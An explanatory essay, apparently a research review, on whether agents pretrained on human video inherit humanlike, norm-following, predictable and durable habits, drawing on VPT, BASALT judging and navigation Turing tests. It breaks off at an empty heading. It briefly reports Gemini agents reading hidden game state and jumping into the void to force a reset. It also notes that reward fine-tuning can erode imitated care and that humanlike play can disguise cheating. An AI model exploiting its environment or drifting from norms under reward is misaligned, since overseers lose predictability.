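# Whether agents pretrained on human video inherit humanlike and predictable dispositions

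## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to act by having it copy recorded behaviour, usually that of people. It appeals to engineers because showing a task is often easier than specifying it. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the alternatives are to write one's preferences into a mathematical function or to let the robot explore by trial and error, which can be costly or unsafe. A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses supervised learning to train a policy to output the action that a person took in the same situation. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on cloning play in the shooting game Quake, lists ALVINN, a road vehicle that a neural network steered in the late 1980s, as an early example.

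Using very large amounts of ordinary video as the source of examples is newer. A video-pretrained agent is one whose first and largest training stage is imitating people in video, called its demonstrators, who may be playing games, using computers, driving or working with their hands.

Some people hope that agents pretrained on human video will be safer because they learn by copying people. Such an agent should act like a person, so it should avoid most of what people avoid without anyone having to draw up a list, and people should be able to predict what it will do next. The forum post *lifelogging for alignment and immortality* gives the most direct version of this argument for video. It proposes that thousands of volunteers wear cameras during all their waking hours for several years. It says a model that learns to predict their actions should be safer than one trained on web text, because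 text hides most of the thinking that produced it. The post also acknowledges that a model that sees only behaviour may fit it with "mental algorithms" unlike human ones and go wrong in unfamiliar situations. It describes this risk as probably small but does not test it.

A reader of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum discussion, pointed out that the human demonstrators may themselves be unsafe in extreme circumstances, and so may the agents that imitate them. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that six published arguments for an extinction risk from imitators of humans are flawed. This is narrower than the everyday claim, because an agent could pose no such risk and still be rude, baffling or dangerous in traffic.

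### How an agent learns to act from video

In text, the next word is itself the action to copy, but video doesn't record the actions that produced what it shows. A recording of someone building a house in Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making things from them, shows the house going up but, as OpenAI explains, does not show which keys the player pressed or how the mouse moved. Without that information, behavioural cloning has no actions to learn to copy.

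Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used a second model to infer the actions missing from video. They paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded the screen and every keypress and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. On recordings held back from training, the model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

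The inverse dynamics model needs so little data because its input includes the frames that follow each action. Predicting a player's next action requires guessing what the player wants, but once the next second of play is visible, the task is only to work out which input would produce that change on the screen. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* gives the example of a "K" appearing in a text box, which very probably means that somebody pressed the K key. Baker and colleagues found the inverse dynamics model about a hundred times more data-efficient than a behavioural clone trained on the same recordings. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would have worked nearly as well as the full set.

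Next came the footage. Web searches turned up about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, already thinned by a keyword filter on titles and descriptions. The team then had workers sort 8,800 frames by hand and trained a classifier on them, which kept only stretches of the game's standard "survival" mode free of logos, face cameras and other overlays. About 70,000 hours remained. The inverse dynamics model labelled all of it with keypresses and mouse movements, and on the labelled video the team trained a policy of half a billion parameters by behavioural cloning, in 30 passes over the data. For a clip of $T$ frames, training minimises

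$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T).$$

$\theta$ is the policy's adjustable weights, $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$, and $a_t$ is the action that the inverse dynamics model, $p_{\text{IDM}}$, assigned to that frame as a label. The term $\pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the labelled action when given only the frames up to $t$, whereas the inverse dynamics model uses the whole clip. The negative logarithm turns each probability into a penalty, which is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for 1 in 2, and about 4.6 for 1 in 100.

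With enough data and a flexible enough network, the policy with the lowest total is the one whose probabilities equal the frequencies in the footage. If seven players in ten turn left at a certain spot, the ideal clone turns left there with probability 0.7. The agent's behavioural prior is its distribution over actions after this training and before any further training.

The formula doesn't account for whether an action was wise, kind or successful, or why the player took it. It also weights every frame equally, so a situation that fills a thousandth of the footage gets a thousandth of the weight in the penalty. An agent can therefore score well overall and still imitate people poorly in rare situations.

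Agents can fail to match human behavior even in common situations. Human players don't use the keyboard or mouse in 35% of frames, and may be waiting for something in the game, pausing or away from the computer. Early clones did nothing in a far larger share of frames, often more than 95%. Baker and colleagues therefore deleted idle frames from the training data, which made the agent more active but also made the data a less faithful record of human play.

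A second mismatch came from the way the policy chose its keys. Suppose that in some situation half of all players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that decides on each of the four keys separately matches the players best by pressing each with probability one half. It then presses each key as often as the players did, but they used only two of the sixteen equally likely combinations, so seven times in eight the agent does something no human did. The team therefore had the policy choose among 8,461 key combinations instead of deciding on each key separately. Both episodes show that an agent can match people on one statistic and still differ greatly from them on another.

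It also matters which people are in the videos, because the agent learned to copy a particular group. As training on web video continued, the policy's predictions of the contractors' play improved at first, then got worse after seven passes through the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that contractors may play differently from people who post videos, or that the two kinds of footage look different.

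Other groups have since applied the method beyond one game. *D2E* (2025) describes an inverse dynamics model meant to label play from many games, including ones absent from its training. *VideoAgentTrek* applies the idea to office software and turns 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million labelled steps. The largest version is FDM-1, a computer-use model from Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company says it trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, used it to label a collection of 11 million hours, and trained FDM-1 on part of the result. It also found that typing improved more slowly on machine-labelled video than on contractors' true keystrokes, which it attributes to labelling errors. A clone trained this way copies the actions that the labelling model inferred, including any it got wrong.

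Action labels can also come from sources other than an inverse dynamics model. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a game-playing agent trained on videos that show the player's controller on screen, with the button presses read from the image. *Cortex* gives the size of that dataset as 40,000 hours, and also describes P2P, an agent cloned from more than 8,300 hours of play with directly recorded inputs. P2P's labels did not have to be inferred, but collecting them requires people who agree to have their keystrokes logged. Much of the research on humanlike agents concerns agents trained on recorded actions, like P2P, or agents that learned from text before they learned to act. The loss may be the same as in pretraining on video, but the labels are cleaner, the data usually scarcer and the demonstrators often hand-picked, so applying results from one kind of training to another requires some care.

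### Four claims in one

"It will act like people, and people know how people act" conflates resemblance to human behaviour, conformity to human norms, predictability to an observer, and durability under further training. Each concerns an agent's dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, including situations absent from training. A few good clips of an agent's behaviour cannot establish any of these properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

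Resemblance means that the agent is humanlike, or hard to tell from a human by a stated judge or statistical measure. Cloning aims directly at resemblance but may achieve it only in part. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) reports on clones of people playing a cooperative card game with hints, trained on recorded moves, not video. Human players sometimes play a card they have been given no hint about. The clones did so too, but in the wrong situations. The method itself seems sound, since a clone of an artificial player, built in the same way, kept that player's pattern of play almost intact (a correlation of 0.967). The paper's explanation is that cloning works where the data are dense. The clones of people learned from at most about 18,300 games. A video corpus is far larger, but it also has little data on some situations.

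Conformity to norms is a separate matter because "norm" has two senses. A descriptive norm is what people commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of or demand. Suppose an office kitchen has a sign asking everyone to wash up, but the sink is full of dirty mugs. A new colleague who learns only by copying others will leave a mug there too, following the descriptive norm and breaking the injunctive one. Behavioural cloning also learns by copying, so it picks up an injunctive norm only to the extent that people obey it on camera. Resemblance can even help break rules, since a cheating program that plays like a person is harder to catch. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) predicts that humanlike movement will make robots safer and more trusted, but also lists cheating in competitive games among the possible misuses of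 humanlike agents.

An agent is predictable if an observer can correctly say beforehand what it will do. This is different from being humanlike. Two strangers who meet on a narrow pavement may keep stepping to the same side because neither foresees the other's move, while a lift is easy to predict though it is nothing like a person. Perfectly cloning human behaviour doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to predict, either. If seven in ten players turn left, an observer who always bets on "left" will be right seven times in ten about both the players and a perfect clone of them. An observer who knows one player well might find that player easier to predict than a clone of the whole group.

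The link between resemblance and predictability still has some support. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes treating the motion a person would choose for a task as evidence of what robot motion that person would find predictable. This is a narrow proposal for measuring expectations. It assumes a known goal and a matching situation, and the paper grants that a human demonstration may not suit a robot's body. The paper also distinguishes predictability from legibility. Motion is legible when it lets an observer infer the agent's goal early. A waiter walking towards a group of tables may move just as everyone expects without revealing which customer the food is for.

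Durability is whether the other three last when training continues. It matters because few developers stop at imitation. Baker and colleagues went on to reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained agent further by trial and error towards a reward. Similarly, a courier who learned to drive from a careful parent may drive carefully on the first day of work, but park on the pavement after a year of being paid per parcel. An observer on the first day could not have known how much of the care would last. Standard Intelligence expects video pretraining to lead to superhuman performance on general computer tasks, but does not claim that the human footage will keep such a system in check. It considers current alignment techniques insufficient to steer a model with human-level learning abilities "predictably and safely".

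### What each kind of evidence can test

Researchers have studied these questions using very different methods, and a result on one part of the claim is easy to confuse with a result on another. For example, a judge who mistakes an agent for a person has tested whether it resembles one, but has not tried to predict its next move and has seen it at only one stage of training.

| Kind of evidence | Can test | Cannot test |
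|---|---|---|
| Observed play | Resemblance, in the situations the agent met | Predictability, as nobody forecast the play; durability, unless observers return after further training |
| People judging how humanlike an agent is | Resemblance, to those judges | Norms, predictability, durability |
| Formal argument | Resemblance, under stated assumptions | Whether the demonstrators' conduct was acceptable; whether real observers can predict the agent |
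| Prediction tests | Predictability | Norms, durability |
| User studies of robots | Predictability and legibility of movement | Norms beyond movement; durability |
| Experiments with bad demonstrations | Norms, when the data contain harmful conduct | Predictability; durability, unless training continues |
| Norm tests | Whether a model can tell approved from disapproved conduct | Whether it acts accordingly; predictability, durability |
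| Cars on public roads | Resemblance and norms in real traffic | The effect of imitation alone, where developers added rules or further training |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Durability of whatever the researchers measured before and after | Any part they did not measure at both points |

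## What video-pretrained agents have been seen to do

### VPT's free play in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues trained a Minecraft agent on web video, then ran it in the game's standard survival mode. The agent, called VPT after the training method, had no goal to pursue and could not take instructions. It saw the screen and chose keypresses and mouse movements 20 times a second. The team ran 2,500 hour-long episodes and counted items the agent collected and made.

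VPT learned to fell trees. A player standing at a tree gets a log by holding down the attack button for three seconds, which is 60 identical actions in a row at 20 actions per second. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would succeed about once in $2^{60}$ attempts. An agent trained from scratch by trial and error never learned to collect logs reliably. VPT also turned logs into planks and occasionally planks into a crafting table, which a player needs to make most of the game's tools.

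The agent also picked flowers and made dyes from them, gathered and ate berries and mushrooms, hunted wild animals, and killed the zombies that come out at night. It swam and crossed rough ground. It found villages generated by the game and took rare items from the chests there. It also climbed by "pillar jumping", in which a player builds a column underfoot by repeatedly jumping and placing a block below before landing.

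The averages over 2,500 hours cover digging, logs, planks, crafting tables and crafting in general. Baker and colleagues describe swimming, pillar jumping and the village chests, and provide some sample videos, but give no rates for them. OpenAI's announcement presented several of these behaviours as skills that people often show in the game. That is a fair description by people who know Minecraft, but it doesn't establish that VPT swims or hunts as often as players do, or in the same circumstances. It also doesn't establish that a stranger would take VPT for a person, which would have to be tested by blind judging.

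Sample videos can prove that an agent does something, but they are a poor guide to how often it does it. If an agent attacks a villager in one hour of play out of seven, someone who watches 20 randomly chosen hours still has about a 5% chance of never seeing an attack, because $(6/7)^{20} \approx 0.05$. Developers' clips are an even worse guide because they are rarely chosen at random.

In free play, the direct comparison between VPT and people is how often they made crafting tables. The contractors made an average of 5.44 an hour, and VPT made 0.19, or about one every five hours. A proficient player needs about 50 seconds to make the first one. A well-chosen clip of VPT would therefore show a familiar routine, but one that VPT rarely carried out.

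Part of the gap may come from which people VPT is compared with. VPT learned from players who post videos, and many of their recordings may show worlds in which they already had a crafting table. A fairer comparison would use those players' own rate from a fresh start. VPT's short memory probably matters too. According to Standard Intelligence, it could take in only six seconds of past video. A person who forgot everything older than that could still swing an axe properly, but would soon forget why they were collecting wood.

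The item counts levelled off about a third of the way through training and did not noticeably fall afterwards, even as VPT got worse at predicting the contractors' next actions.

### Village raids after training on house-building

Baker and colleagues then continued the behavioural cloning on smaller, more specialised sets of recordings. For one set, contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house, mainly from wood, sand and dirt. The agent trained on these recordings made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original agent, 59 times as many planks and 7 times as many logs. It also made wooden and then stone tools, which the original agent never did.

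If the 213-fold increase is measured from the earlier average of 0.19, the agent was making about 40 crafting tables an hour, roughly seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. A person usually makes one and reuses it. The agent probably made so many because it had learned what people do in the first ten minutes of building a house but was run for a full hour. It now made far too many tables instead of far too few, though a clip of it making any one of them could still look perfectly human.

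The team also saw this agent "more frequently raiding villages" and hunting animals for food, but they give no rate for either behaviour before or after the extra training. The agent may have been copying house-builders who took materials from villages, or it may have reached more villages because it had become more capable. The impression could also have come from a few unusual episodes among those the researchers happened to watch.

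A second specialised dataset came from web videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". Training on it raised crafting 5.5-fold, but the researchers saw only better execution of old behaviours and no new ones. This counts slightly against the idea that skill alone leads to more raiding. The evidence is weak because this agent improved much less than the house-builder, and nobody published a count of raids for either.

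"Raiding" may also be too strong a word, because villagers are computer-controlled characters and players commonly take what is in village chests. An agent that does the same is following a descriptive norm of the game. It would be worrying if an agent emptied another player's chest on a shared server, where the movements are nearly identical but the owner would mind. The free-play tests didn't include other players. Even if a VPT agent killed a villager, that would not by itself show what the agent was aiming at.

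### Later agents that did not start from a language model

FDM-1, a computer-use model that Standard Intelligence presented in February 2026, is the closest successor to VPT in method and was trained on far more video. It can process nearly two hours of video at once. In the company's demonstrations, it models a gear in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and steers a real car round a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys after extra training on less than an hour of driving data. It also finds a bug in a mock banking app by trying to reach as many different states of the app as possible. Few customers use a banking app that way, though some software testers do, so this demonstration is better evidence of skill than of resemblance to ordinary users.

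The company made the Blender demonstration on a virtual machine that can save a session and resume from the same point repeatedly, so the clip may not show one unbroken attempt. Its regular tests cover typing, memory, hitting targets with the mouse, operating menus and computer-aided design, with 5,000 runs per task at each stage of training. The tests measure task performance, so an agent could improve on all of them while becoming less like a person, for instance by never hesitating or mistyping.

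FDM-1 had never encountered a delay between an action and its effect on the screen, so Standard Intelligence cut the round trip to 11 milliseconds to make tests resemble training. The agent's behaviour in those tests may not carry over to slower connections. People on a bad connection tend to wait, click again, and complain, but the demonstrations don't show whether FDM-1 is disposed to do anything similar.

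*NitroGen* uses behavioural cloning on more varied footage, from over 1,000 games. Its agent fights in 3D action games, makes precisely timed moves in 2D platform games and explores procedurally generated worlds. After fine-tuning on games it had not seen, it had success rates up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than agents trained from scratch. Like FDM-1's tests, these success rates measure competence. The footage comes from players who display their button presses on screen, and they may well be keener or more skilled than most.

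General Intuition, a company that trains agents to imitate play in gamers' clips, has agents that reportedly make human-like errors and also play at a superhuman level. These reports are compatible, because players tend to save their best moments, and an agent that copies them will also copy some ordinary mistakes. But it is hard to tell from a clip whether an error is human-like, since any agent can walk into a wall. The error is evidence of resemblance if the agent walks into the same walls as people, about as often, and recovers in the same way.

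### Agents built on language models

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built instead on Gemini, the company's family of general-purpose models. It says the agent has developed from following instructions, as the first SIMA did, into an "interactive gaming companion". When a user asks it to build a shelter, it divides the job into steps and carries them out with controls similar to a keyboard and mouse. Mint's *Meet Google DeepMind's SIMA 2* reports that it was trained on human demonstrations together with annotations that Gemini wrote. It did better than the first SIMA in two environments that were new to it, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft.

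Mint's headline describes SIMA 2 as exploring games "like a human", but the article's evidence is mostly about planning and following instructions. The article lists two limits: a short memory of past interactions and difficulty with tasks that need many steps of reasoning. SIMA 2 also trains on skills it learns from its own play. As it learns more this way, a smaller share of its experience comes from watching people, so it becomes less safe to assume that human demonstrations explain its behavior.

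Sometimes "humanlike" refers only to an agent's interface. Playground.ru's *miHoYo создала ИИ, способный самостоятельно проходить Honkai* describes Gamer, an agent from the games company miHoYo, as practically imitating a person at a computer. By this it means that Gamer looks at the screen five times a second and uses ordinary keyboard and mouse commands, with no access to the game's code. Any agent with the same interface would fit the description, whatever it had learned from.

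Game-TARS also uses a keyboard and mouse. *IPR 1* (2026) reports that it was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, the small units into which a model divides text and images, drawn from operating systems, the web and simulation games. In Minecraft, browser-based 3D games and shooting games, it often outperforms general-purpose models of similar size that handle both images and text. Like most of these results, this one is about how well the agent plays, and an agent could score highly with a style of play that no person would recognise.

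Lumine 2, a recent agent, learned from over 10,000 hours of play in 134 games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the agent completed the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a long role-playing game, in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. It also finished an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that was absent from its training data. The agent keeps 24 seconds of recent images and a record of earlier events that reaches back several minutes, which gives it much more context than VPT had. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba.

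Faisal compares the Cyberpunk time with the roughly 27.3 hours that a website tracking completion times estimates an average player needs. The two times are close, but they measure speed, not conduct. One player may finish in 24 hours by skipping conversations, and another by fighting efficiently while listening to every word. The developers' published material also omits success rates for individual games and the number of retries, and nobody had independently reproduced the results when Faisal wrote.

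Zou attributes Lumine 2's recurring failures to memory and to the difficulty of learning from what has just happened, and finds that control of the keyboard and mouse is no longer the main obstacle. A headline in the Japanese games press referred more warmly to the agent's rather clumsy side, which makes the failures sound human. An agent that forgets a conversation from ten minutes ago because the conversation has dropped out of a fixed-size record may look absent-minded on screen, but the cause hardly resembles human absent-mindedness.

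There is also some evidence that the agent's abilities change with training. HeadTopics' *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も* summarises tests of close combat, shooting, menus, navigation and driving. All five skills improved during the first long stage of training on gameplay. Further training improved most tasks but lowered the shooting score. The tests measured skills, and habits might be more or less stable, but a video of the agent at one stage of training is not a safe guide to the next.

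### Video, text or the game itself

If an agent like Lumine 2 entered a village to look for food, it might be copying players in its training footage, or it might be drawing on written advice to new players that its underlying language model could have absorbed before it saw any gameplay. The behaviour would look the same in both cases, so watching it can't reveal the source. This attribution problem affects every agent that starts from a language model.

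The instructions in the first version of *Lumine* (2025) describe the model as "an experienced Genshin Impact PC player" who is good with keyboard and mouse, and direct it to plan the next 200 milliseconds of input in six steps. If such an agent plays like an experienced player, its behavior may come partly from the recordings and partly from what the model had already learned from text about experienced players.

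Four agents using Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft in just over 27 hours. According to Playground.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft*, they received coordinates, inventories and the state of nearby creatures as text and wrote 2,783 programs to act on this information, without looking at the screen or pressing keys. Playtech.ro's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore* describes them as general-purpose coding agents of the kind that engineers use for everyday software work.

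Yet some of what they did would fit into a list of VPT's humanlike habits. One agent scouted villages and collected food. The group built shelters exactly two blocks high from which to fight endermen, which are three blocks tall, and later climbed towers by raising columns of earth beneath themselves. Village visits and pillar climbing don't require an agent to have cloned anyone's keystrokes, so neither habit identifies the training that produced it. The run doesn't prove that text alone is enough, because Gemini models also learn from images and video. The same agents also did things that few viewers would have described as humanlike. They read the final dragon's internal state from the game's data and, when the dragon got stuck, all jumped into the void for six minutes to make the game reset it.

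Some humanlike behavior may also come from the game itself. Minecraft requires wood for nearly everything, so any agent that makes progress will cut down trees, however it learned to play. Habits the game doesn't require are better evidence of what an agent learned from video. For example, human players hop while they run, swing the camera around while they wait, and rearrange things unnecessarily. These actions bring little reward and people seldom describe them in writing, so an agent that showed them at human rates would be more likely to have learned them from video.

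VPT is the easiest case to interpret because it had no language model and chose its actions from the screen alone. Trial and error from scratch failed, so the game alone is unlikely to explain VPT's tree-felling, and imitation is by far the best explanation. Nobody ran a similar comparison for pillar jumping or the use of village chests, though video is still the likely explanation.

FDM-1 is a less clear-cut case than it first seems because it learned from text as well as video. Standard Intelligence did not start from a model already trained on text, but the training included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, mainly to ground the agent in language and prepare it for later training on instructions. Screen recordings also contain a lot of writing, and much of what a computer user does is type. If FDM-1 saved its work before closing a program, it could have learned that from watching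 people do it or from a narrator's reminder to save.

The company has one comparison that bears on what the pretraining caused. On the driving data, FDM-1 began with 50% accuracy at predicting whether the driver would press left, right or nothing, well above a version with the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video, so the pretraining helped. But the comparison removes all of that pretraining at once, so it can't show which part helped. It also measures how well the model predicts a driver's keypresses, not the habits of an agent acting on its own.

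A better-controlled experiment would train several agents that differ in one ingredient at a time. One could start from a language model and another from random weights, both trained on the same footage. A third could start from the language model and see no footage. Researchers would then count a few habits, chosen in advance, in each agent and in the demonstrators, from the same starting situations. They could also remove every village from the footage and check whether agents trained on it still raided villages. Using directly recorded inputs, like those used to train the P2P agent, would keep labelling errors out of the comparison.

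The obstacle is partly compute, since Baker and colleagues needed about nine days on 720 graphics processors to train VPT once. Smaller agents would need less, and the team used some with about a seventh as many parameters to study the effect of more data. But those agents made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of footage, so a smaller version of the experiment could easily produce agents too limited to show the habits in question.

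## Experiments in which people judge how humanlike an agent is

A Minecraft competition included an agent built on VPT, and its judges answered a question about human-likeness, but nobody had blind judges assess VPT's own free play. In two other studies, people judged agents that learned by trial and error, without imitating anyone.

### The BASALT comparisons in Minecraft

BASALT is a series of competitions with tasks that are easy to describe but hard to turn into a score. Players have between 3 and 12 minutes to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a "picture" of it, pen two animals of the same kind beside a village house, or build a new house in the style of the village.

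In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published the judgements from the 2022 round. Sixty-five paid workers made 3,049 paired comparisons of 17 players: 13 competition entries, a behavioural cloning baseline, an agent that acted at random and two human experts who also co-wrote the paper. The workers had passed a short quiz on Minecraft. For each comparison, they watched two videos of the same task from the same starting point, chose the better player or declared a draw, and explained their choice. They also answered narrower questions, including "Which player seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)?"

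The organisers used TrueSkill to turn people's choices of the better player into scores. Like chess ratings, TrueSkill infers each player's strength from who beats whom. The organisers rescaled the ratings on each task so that the average was zero, then averaged each player's ratings across the four tasks. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the teams built their agents.

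| Player | How it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | Keyboard and mouse | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | Keyboard and mouse | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning entry | Hand-written scripts and image detectors, with a fine-tuned VPT model for moving around | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | Found the most similar moment in human demonstrations and copied the actions recorded there | 0.13 |
| Cloning baseline | VPT with further behavioural cloning on demonstrations of the tasks | −0.32 |
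| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

These scores measure how well each player did the task, not how human it looked. They do show that VPT with more cloning was far behind people in 2022, and that a good deal of hand-written code helped. GoUp, for example, built its houses from fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent copied actions that a person had taken in a similar-looking situation, yet it performed only slightly above average overall, so copying a series of human actions doesn't necessarily reproduce what a human would do.

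The separate answers on human-likeness are less informative than one would hope. Milani and colleagues present them in *BEDD* as bar charts, without giving the numbers in the text, and report that no machine-learning agent outperformed the humans on any factor the judges rated. Unsurprisingly, then, the VPT-based baseline did not seem more humanlike than the human players. The charts cover only the 394 comparisons among the six players in the table, spread over four tasks. However, the raw answers are public, so anyone can calculate how often judges found the baseline more humanlike than, say, GoUp.

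### The questions about harm to villages

In the two village tasks, the organisers told players not to harm the village, and gave as examples taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. Judges then had to say whether each player had done any such harm. This is one of the few cases in which people have checked a VPT-based agent's behaviour against an explicit norm about how it should behave. Judges were not asked separately about cruelty to animals, and the rules for the animal pen task let players kill surplus animals that wandered in.

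*BEDD* also presents the harm answers as bar charts, so its general finding that no machine-learning agent did better than the humans applies to them. But a good score on this question can be misleading, because an agent that only makes small random movements in place for five minutes does little damage to the village. Milani and colleagues advise anyone using the data to check that the random agent scores poorly on everything except harm, where they expect it to do well. Testing whether an agent respects a village would require comparing players about equally able to damage it.

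If the BASALT baseline left villages alone, the reason might be the instructions given to 20 or so contractors rather than generally decent behavior in web video. The contractors who recorded the demonstrations had the same instruction as the agents, so the last stage of the baseline's training used footage of people who had been told to behave well. Baker and colleagues' house-building agent, which they thought raided villages more often after extra training, had learned from different recordings.

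### Turing tests of navigation

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) used a much simpler task in a commercial action game. A player lands on a large map and has to reach one of 16 possible destinations. The researchers switched off attacks and special abilities, so people could judge only how the player got there.

The two agents learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for approaching and reaching the destination, a small penalty for each step and a larger one for dying. The "symbolic" agent received numbers such as the direction and distance of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Sixty employees of the researchers' institution watched pairs of clips and said which was more likely to be human. Half of them compared people with the hybrid agent and were right 84% of the time on average. The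 other half compared people with the symbolic agent and were right 77% of the time. Both agents reached their destinations reliably, so doing the task well was not enough to make them look human.

Judges also saw the two agents side by side and mostly found the hybrid agent more humanlike, yet the hybrid was easier to tell from a person (84%, against 77% for the other agent). That difference is only just statistically significant and comes from two different groups of judges, so it may be due to chance. Judging which of two agents is more humanlike may also be different from judging whether an agent can be told from a human. The side-by-side results varied between the groups too. In the group that had been comparing the hybrid with people, 78% of choices favoured it, but only 62% did in the other group. Devlin and colleagues suggest that what judges have already seen may influence what looks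 human to them.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) tried to build an agent that would pass as human. They watched the two earlier agents and saw that these swung the camera wildly or turned abruptly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved too slowly. They took the hybrid agent's design and added a reward penalty for each of these three faults, such as 0.05 for every collision with a wall. They also gave the agent finer steering, with 14 possible actions instead of 8. The new agent also learned by reinforcement learning, and it had no human demonstrations to copy.

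People couldn't tell the new agent from a human player. Ninety-two judges each compared six pairs of clips, and the median judge was right half the time, no better than guessing. For each of the two older agents, the median judge out of 50 was right 83% of the time. All three agents took about equally long to reach the destination, so the new agent didn't pass as human by being better at the task.

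An agent can therefore look human without imitating people, at least in a few seconds of running across a map. The developer only needs to know what looks wrong and penalise it. If an agent trained without human demonstrations can pass as human, passing isn't evidence that a video-pretrained agent has taken on human dispositions from its footage. A developer could use the same method to make an agent's movement look human even if its other habits are nothing like a person's.

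Milani and colleagues counted the agent as passing the Turing test if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50%. Passing therefore shows only that the study failed to find a difference, not that there is none. All 92 judges also saw the same six pairs of clips, so recruiting more judges would make the result for those pairs more precise but provide little evidence about other pairs. The median score could also be three out of six even if almost every judge got one particular pair right and another wrong.

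### The cues judges named

The judges in *Navigates Like Me* had to explain their choices, and the researchers sorted 395 of the explanations by the cues they mentioned. Smoothness of movement was by far the most common, making up about 40% of the cues for humanlike behaviour and about 49% of the cues for behaviour that did not seem human. Judges also considered whether the player responded to its surroundings, for instance by staying on the path or collecting useful items, and whether it seemed to know where it was going. Some mentioned collisions, compared the player with how they play themselves, or cited only a feeling.

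Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned much the same cues but interpreted them differently. Accurate judges more often described smooth movement as human, while inaccurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Treating jerky movement as a sign of a machine works only until a developer trains the jerkiness away, as this team did.

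Judges' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were about as confident when judging the symbolic agent, which they usually detected, as when judging the new agent, which they did not usually detect. Experience with video games made no measurable difference to accuracy. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and that experience would matter more in the full game.

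It isn't clear that all the judges were answering the same question. The researchers asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". One judge objected that the character's jump would have badly hurt a real person. Another thought that a character bumping into a wall looked human, because players do that when they glance away from the screen. Of 53 explanations the researchers reviewed, 11 were clearly about how people control a game character, 2 were clearly about walking in real life, and 40 could have meant either. For a video-pretrained agent, the comparison that matters is with how people control a game character, since its demonstrators were sitting at a keyboard.

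### Whether judges confuse skill with human-likeness

In BASALT, workers could easily have confused human-likeness with skill. They were there to judge which player did the task better, and the same form also asked about human-likeness. One worker complained that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot", seeming to treat poor performance and botlike behavior as much the same.

The 2021 competition separated humanlikeness from performance more clearly. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the organisers gave a prize for the most humanlike agent. The comparisons worked as they did for the main ranking, except that judges picked the more humanlike player instead of the better one. KAIROS won both. This competition predates VPT, and KAIROS's agent learned to navigate by imitating recorded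 human demonstrations but followed hand-written routines for much of the rest of its behaviour. The runner-up in the main ranking had learned entirely from demonstrations and had almost the same overall score.

One double victory can't prove that judges were rewarding skill. Even if they were, this was sensible, because human players in BASALT were much better than any agent, so whoever finished the waterfall was probably a person. Skill becomes a less useful cue as agents improve, though. The judging studies described here date from 2021 to 2023, and agents such as Lumine 2 have since become far more capable, so a judge who relied on skill would now be easy to fool.

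Judges who rely on competence can also misjudge people. In the BASALT demonstrations, Milani and colleagues found a contractor who was supposed to look for a cave but seemed to be just playing Minecraft, making stone tools and so on. In another recording, the player finished a waterfall and then stared at it for three minutes until time ran out. An agent that faithfully copied either player would probably look like a broken bot to a judge. *BEDD* raises the question of whether an agent should resemble a novice or an expert. Its own human players were experts, so its standard for humanlike play is expert play.

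In the navigation studies, judges could still spot two of the three agents when skill was held about equal, so they were not relying on skill alone. But these studies don't measure how much weight judges give to skill when it differs between players, as it usually does. The BASALT data could help here, because judges called the overall performance a draw in 1,135 of the 3,049 comparisons. If they still tended to find one kind of player more humanlike in those pairs, they must have been judging by something other than overall skill. Comparing the VPT-based baseline with scripted agents in this way would be the most direct test so far of whether video pretraining makes an agent look more human.

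### Measuring resemblance without judges

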